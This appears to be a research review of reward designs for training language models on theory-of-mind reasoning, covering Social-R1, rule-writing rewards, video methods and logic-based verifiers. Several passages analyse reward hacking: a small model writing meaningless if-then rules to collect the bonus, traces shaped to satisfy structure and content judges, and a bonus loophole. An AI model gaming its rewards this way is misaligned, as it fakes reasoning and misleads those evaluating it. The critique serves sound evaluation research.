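*Social-R1*, by Wu and colleagues, aims to reduce option matching, in which a model argues for a listed answer instead of working one out. In one test story, a robot named Grimmo lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. He spins on the spot, and the model is asked what he might be imitating. A model trained with the answer reward alone starts with "First, I need to look at the options" and goes back and forth between a dancer and a floating cloud, neither of which Grimmo can have seen. The model trained with the full method first works out what Grimmo could have seen, then chooses a glowing mushroom.

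The method rewards a trace for going through four stages in order: noticing social cues, interpreting them, clarifying the characters' goals and choosing a response. The total reward is

R = R_format × [w_o R_answer + τ(w_s R_structure + w_c R_content)] × R_length.

The weight on the answer, w_o, is 2. The weights on structure and content start at 1 and rise during training, so the answer matters most at first. The factor τ scales the two reasoning rewards together. Each of the three new terms has its own check:

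- **Structure.** GPT-4o judges whether the trace follows the four stages without skipping ahead to a conclusion.
- **Content.** A second model, trained for the purpose, scores whether each stage is faithful to the story and gets the characters' mental states right.
- **Length.** A formula penalizes repeated phrases and multiplies the reward by σ((L − 400)/50) × σ((2500 − L)/50), where L is the length of the trace and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1.

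The length term discourages reasoning collapse. It is about 0.0004 for a three-word trace like the half-billion-parameter model's "reasoning process here", so any reasonable longer response in the same group would score higher.

Wu and colleagues trained the content judge on 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference explanation for each of the 700 training questions, and GPT-5 scored sampled reasoning traces against these explanations. Many pairs matched good reasoning with poor reasoning that had reached the right answer, a difference that a reward based only on the answer can't detect. The judge picked the better reasoning in 89.2% of held-out pairs and agreed with human experts on 87.5% of a sample of 200.

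The table shows the results when the researchers left out each reward in turn. The averages, in per cent, are recalculated from the scores on eight tests.

| Rewards | 4B, average | 4B, Hi-ToM | 8B, average | 8B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Answer, without the reasoning rewards | 63.3 | 52.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| All except length | 67.5 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
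| All except structure | 66.6 | 56.2 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| All except content | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| All | 68.8 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |

The reasoning rewards add 5.5 points to the smaller model's average and 3.1 to the larger one's. The answer reward alone provides nearly four-fifths of the larger model's total improvement, so most of the benefit comes from training on hard questions. Most of the rest comes from Hi-ToM and ToMBench-Hard. On ToMBench-Hard, which has only 100 test questions, the score rises from 50.4% to 62.8%.

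It isn't clear which reward produces the gains. On Hi-ToM, the test closest to pure belief tracking, removing the length reward lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 8 points, while removing the structure or content reward lowers it by about a point or less. For the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the structure or content reward lowers the score by 7 to 10 points, and removing the length reward lowers it by 2. A reward that taught belief tracking should help both models in the same way. The table may also contain an error, because without the structure reward the two models have identical ToMBench scores in all six categories.

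The traces did change in the intended direction. At the first stage, the model trained without reasoning rewards often mentioned the answer options more than five times. The fully trained model hardly mentioned them until the last stage, and then only about 1.3 times. In a human audit of 80 questions, removing the content reward lowered the share of correct interpretations from 77.5% to 71.3%, a difference of five traces.

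A model could satisfy these checks by learning to write what the judges score highly. The structure reward requires only four stages in the right order, whatever they contain. The content judge is a better check, but it disagrees with experts on one pair in eight, and training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

The explanations behind the content judge also have a weakness. o3 was given the correct answer before writing them, so it was explaining an answer it already had, which the method is meant to prevent. This matters most when the answer is doubtful. In one story, Isabella loves rainforests, her mother prefers museums, and the question is where Isabella will invite Ethan. The answer key gives a museum tour, but DeepSeek-R1 chooses a rainforest trek, which seems at least as sensible. The fully trained model chooses the museum by assuming that Isabella wants a compromise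 with her mother's tastes. Wu and colleagues present this trace as an example of human-like reasoning, but it reads much more like a justification for an option already chosen.

### One rule before the answer

Oh and colleagues ask the model for less text. Before answering, it writes only one if-then rule connecting what a character perceives, believes and does. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it to make the latte. The idea is that models often get each inference right but fail to connect them.

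The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | OpenToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 32.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 66.7 |
| Supervised, rule and answer | 31.3 | 60.6 | 84.0 | 69.6 | 61.4 |
| Reward, free-form reasoning | 35.3 | 71.4 | 87.2 | 74.1 | 67.0 |
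| Reward, rule | 47.0 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 |

With reward training, rules beat free-form reasoning by 7.2 points and used an average of 25 tokens instead of 52. Brevity alone doesn't explain the advantage. When Oh and colleagues told the free-form model to reason in about one sentence, its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose by less than 2 points, to 37.4%, compared with 47.2% for rules in the same run. But supervised training to imitate rules lowered accuracy by 5 points compared with training on answers alone.

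The comparison isn't quite fair to free-form reasoning, however, because only the rule-writing models had a warm-up before reward training. In it, they learned from up to 100 examples per dataset with rules written by GPT-5-mini. Without the warm-up, rules beat free-form reasoning by only 0.84 points, and the warm-up added another 5.95. Most of the benefit may therefore come from starting with good examples or from learning the output format early. Giving a free-form model its own warm-up would test this.

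The reward barely checks the rule itself. A response gets +0.5 if its rule contains the word "if" followed by some text, and −0.5 otherwise. The answer earns +2 if correct and −2 if incorrect. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't depend on whether the rule is true or whether the model uses it.

The smallest model exploited this. For the ToMi story in which Noah leaves the patio before Hannah moves the sweater, it wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and then correctly answered "bucket". Larger models wrote better rules, but some of these also left out the character's point of view. When asked whether a pear is still in its initial place from Anderson's perspective, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote only that if Simon moved the pear, it isn't there. This rule covers only the pear's location, so it would give the same answer if Anderson had never come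 back.

Even a reference rule can be wrong. In a Hi-ToM story, Jackson leaves a cellar, then Charlotte moves some corn from a blue chest to a green crate while Benjamin watches. The question is where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is, and the correct answer is the blue chest. Under GPT-5-mini's rule, the answer would be the green crate, because that is where Benjamin saw Charlotte put the corn, but Jackson doesn't know that Benjamin saw this.

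Oh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the rules along with the stories. Rules from models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy. Rules from larger models raised it, except on Hi-ToM when the rules came from the 3-billion-parameter model. A small model can therefore benefit from being trained to write rules even when those rules mislead another model. This suggests that the small model's own answers don't depend on what its rules say. The larger models' rules contain useful information, but some of it could be a strong hint about the answer, since a rule can name the container.

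### Versions for video

Two studies apply similar ideas to models that watch videos. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train a model to act as a household robot. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on a table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back to look for it. The model writes six layers of reasoning: perception, belief, desire, intention, a decision and a list of actions. A language model turns these layers into short items, and a program compares the items with human annotations. The reward weights matching single items at 0.2, matching adjacent pairs at 0.3 and the longest matching sequence at 0.5.

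Adding this reward to supervised training raised the share of correct actions from 10.5% to 15.4%. Training with the reward but without supervised training first reached only 0.4%. The comparison covers beliefs, but it measures similarity to one annotator's account, so it can penalize sound reasoning that differs from that account. It can also reward a model for always writing that the person expects the object to be where they left it. This could match many annotations, because the robot has to correct a false belief in 390 of the 590 scenarios.

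Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality vs Counterfactual*, don't inspect the trace at all. They show the model a first-person video with its frames in the right order and again with the frames shuffled, and ask the same question about the person's goals, beliefs or next action. If p is the share of correct responses for the real order and p̃ the share for the shuffled one, correct responses get a bonus of 0.3 when

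p > μp̃.

A model that ignores the order of events should do equally well on both versions and get no bonus. But under the researchers' main setting, μ = 0.8, a model that is always right on both versions earns the bonus even if it ignores the order, since 1 is greater than 0.8. Setting μ = 1 closes this loophole, and accuracy was slightly lower with that setting (84.0% instead of 84.7%).

The gains are also small in absolute terms. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.7% on 150 familiar questions (three more right answers) and from 52.5% to 57.5% on 120 questions from another dataset (six more).

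The principle would suit written stories better. Shuffling frames destroys information, but changing whether Ella is in the room when Mila moves the tomato creates a new story with a definite answer. Rewarding the model only when it answers both versions correctly would penalize any shortcut that fails on the edited story, whatever the model wrote in its trace.

### Checking each belief against a simulator

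The most direct check would compare every belief in the trace with the correct one. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this, using dynamic epistemic logic, a formal theory of how events change what people believe. The logic represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and records which of them each character considers possible. A character believes something if it is true in all of those worlds.

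The logic treats events the same way, because characters can differ about what has just happened. When Gracie moves the tomato to the red bucket, she and William consider only the move possible. Benjamin, who has left, considers it possible only that nothing happened. The logic then pairs worlds with events. A character in world w, after event e, considers the pair (w′, e′) possible if w′ was possible from w and e′ is possible from e. Benjamin therefore still believes the tomato is in the blue bathtub, and the same calculation gives Gracie's belief about his belief.

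Wu, Xie and colleagues generated 20,000 examples with the Hi-ToM script and had GPT-4o-mini reason about them step by step. A simulator based on the logic labelled each step as correct or incorrect, so no human or language model had to judge the steps. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to predict these labels. At test time, a small model writes up to 1,024 reasoning traces for a question, the verifier scores their steps, and the answer with the highest total score is selected.

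On Hi-ToM, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 47.4% to 81.0% and Qwen3-4B's from 75.1% to 84.5%. Majority voting among the same kind of samples didn't help, so the gain comes from the verifier and not just from sampling more answers. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used whichever of four ways of combining the step scores worked best.

This method selects traces but doesn't train the model that writes them. Wu, Xie and colleagues considered reinforcement learning too expensive. Their verifier is a learned model, and it may have picked up Hi-ToM's regularities, since the training and test stories come from the same generator. A training reward could avoid this problem by using the simulator's labels directly.

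No published study seems to have done this for story characters' beliefs. The nearest case from 2026 is *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, in which a visual agent gathers information about something hidden. The agent lists the answers it still considers possible, and the environment calculates exactly which answers the evidence allows. The reward therefore needs no judge, but it can check only the agent's own belief, not its view of somebody else's.

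For the tomato story, a model could fill in the table of beliefs before answering, and the Hi-ToM script could grade it. Partial credit would be a mistake, because a model that ignored the characters and wrote the tomato's true location in every column would get 23 of the 35 entries right, or 66%. A model that stopped updating each character's belief when that character left would get 34, missing only what Ella believes after Benjamin's message. The reward would therefore have to require a perfect table, and the stories would need plenty of messages, returns and secret witnesses. The model could still fill in the table correctly and then use a shortcut to answer. To prevent this, the model could also list who witnessed each event, and a program could work out the answer from that list.

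Such grading is possible because the program that writes a templated story also decides what happens, who sees it and whom the characters trust. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much has to be specified. Its method, RecToM, builds Gracie's view of the story, then William's view within Gracie's, and so on. It reaches 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The beliefs it builds satisfy KD45, a standard logic in which people accept what follows from their beliefs, don't contradict themselves, and are right about what they do and don't believe. But RecToM needs separate rules for each dataset about who can observe what. On Hi-ToM, for example, everybody notices entrances and exits, while only the speaker and listener notice a private message.

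A natural story has no such rules and no record of events. A language model would first have to translate the prose into formal actions, as in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. That paper's program runs the actions and checks the resulting states exactly, but it can't detect whether the translation left out an event, such as a character glancing through a window. Some of the beliefs attributed to characters are also open to dispute. People mostly rejected ToMi's answer when the story involved an apple and a pantry, and a simulator would have marked them wrong.

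When a question has no exact answer, researchers use a judge instead. *ZenGen* (2026) rewards correct answers to questions that have a key and uses a language model to grade responses to open-ended ones. The judge's criteria include whether a response tracks changing beliefs and keeps them separate from facts. A judge can cover far more of social life than a simulator can, but using one brings back the risk that the model learns to sound as if it were tracking beliefs without doing so.

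Infilled stories partly avoid this problem because they read more like natural prose and keep the program's record of who knew what. A reward based on that record could check a model's reasoning about where Evelyn thinks the typewriter is, but not about how Sam feels about losing his rubber duck.
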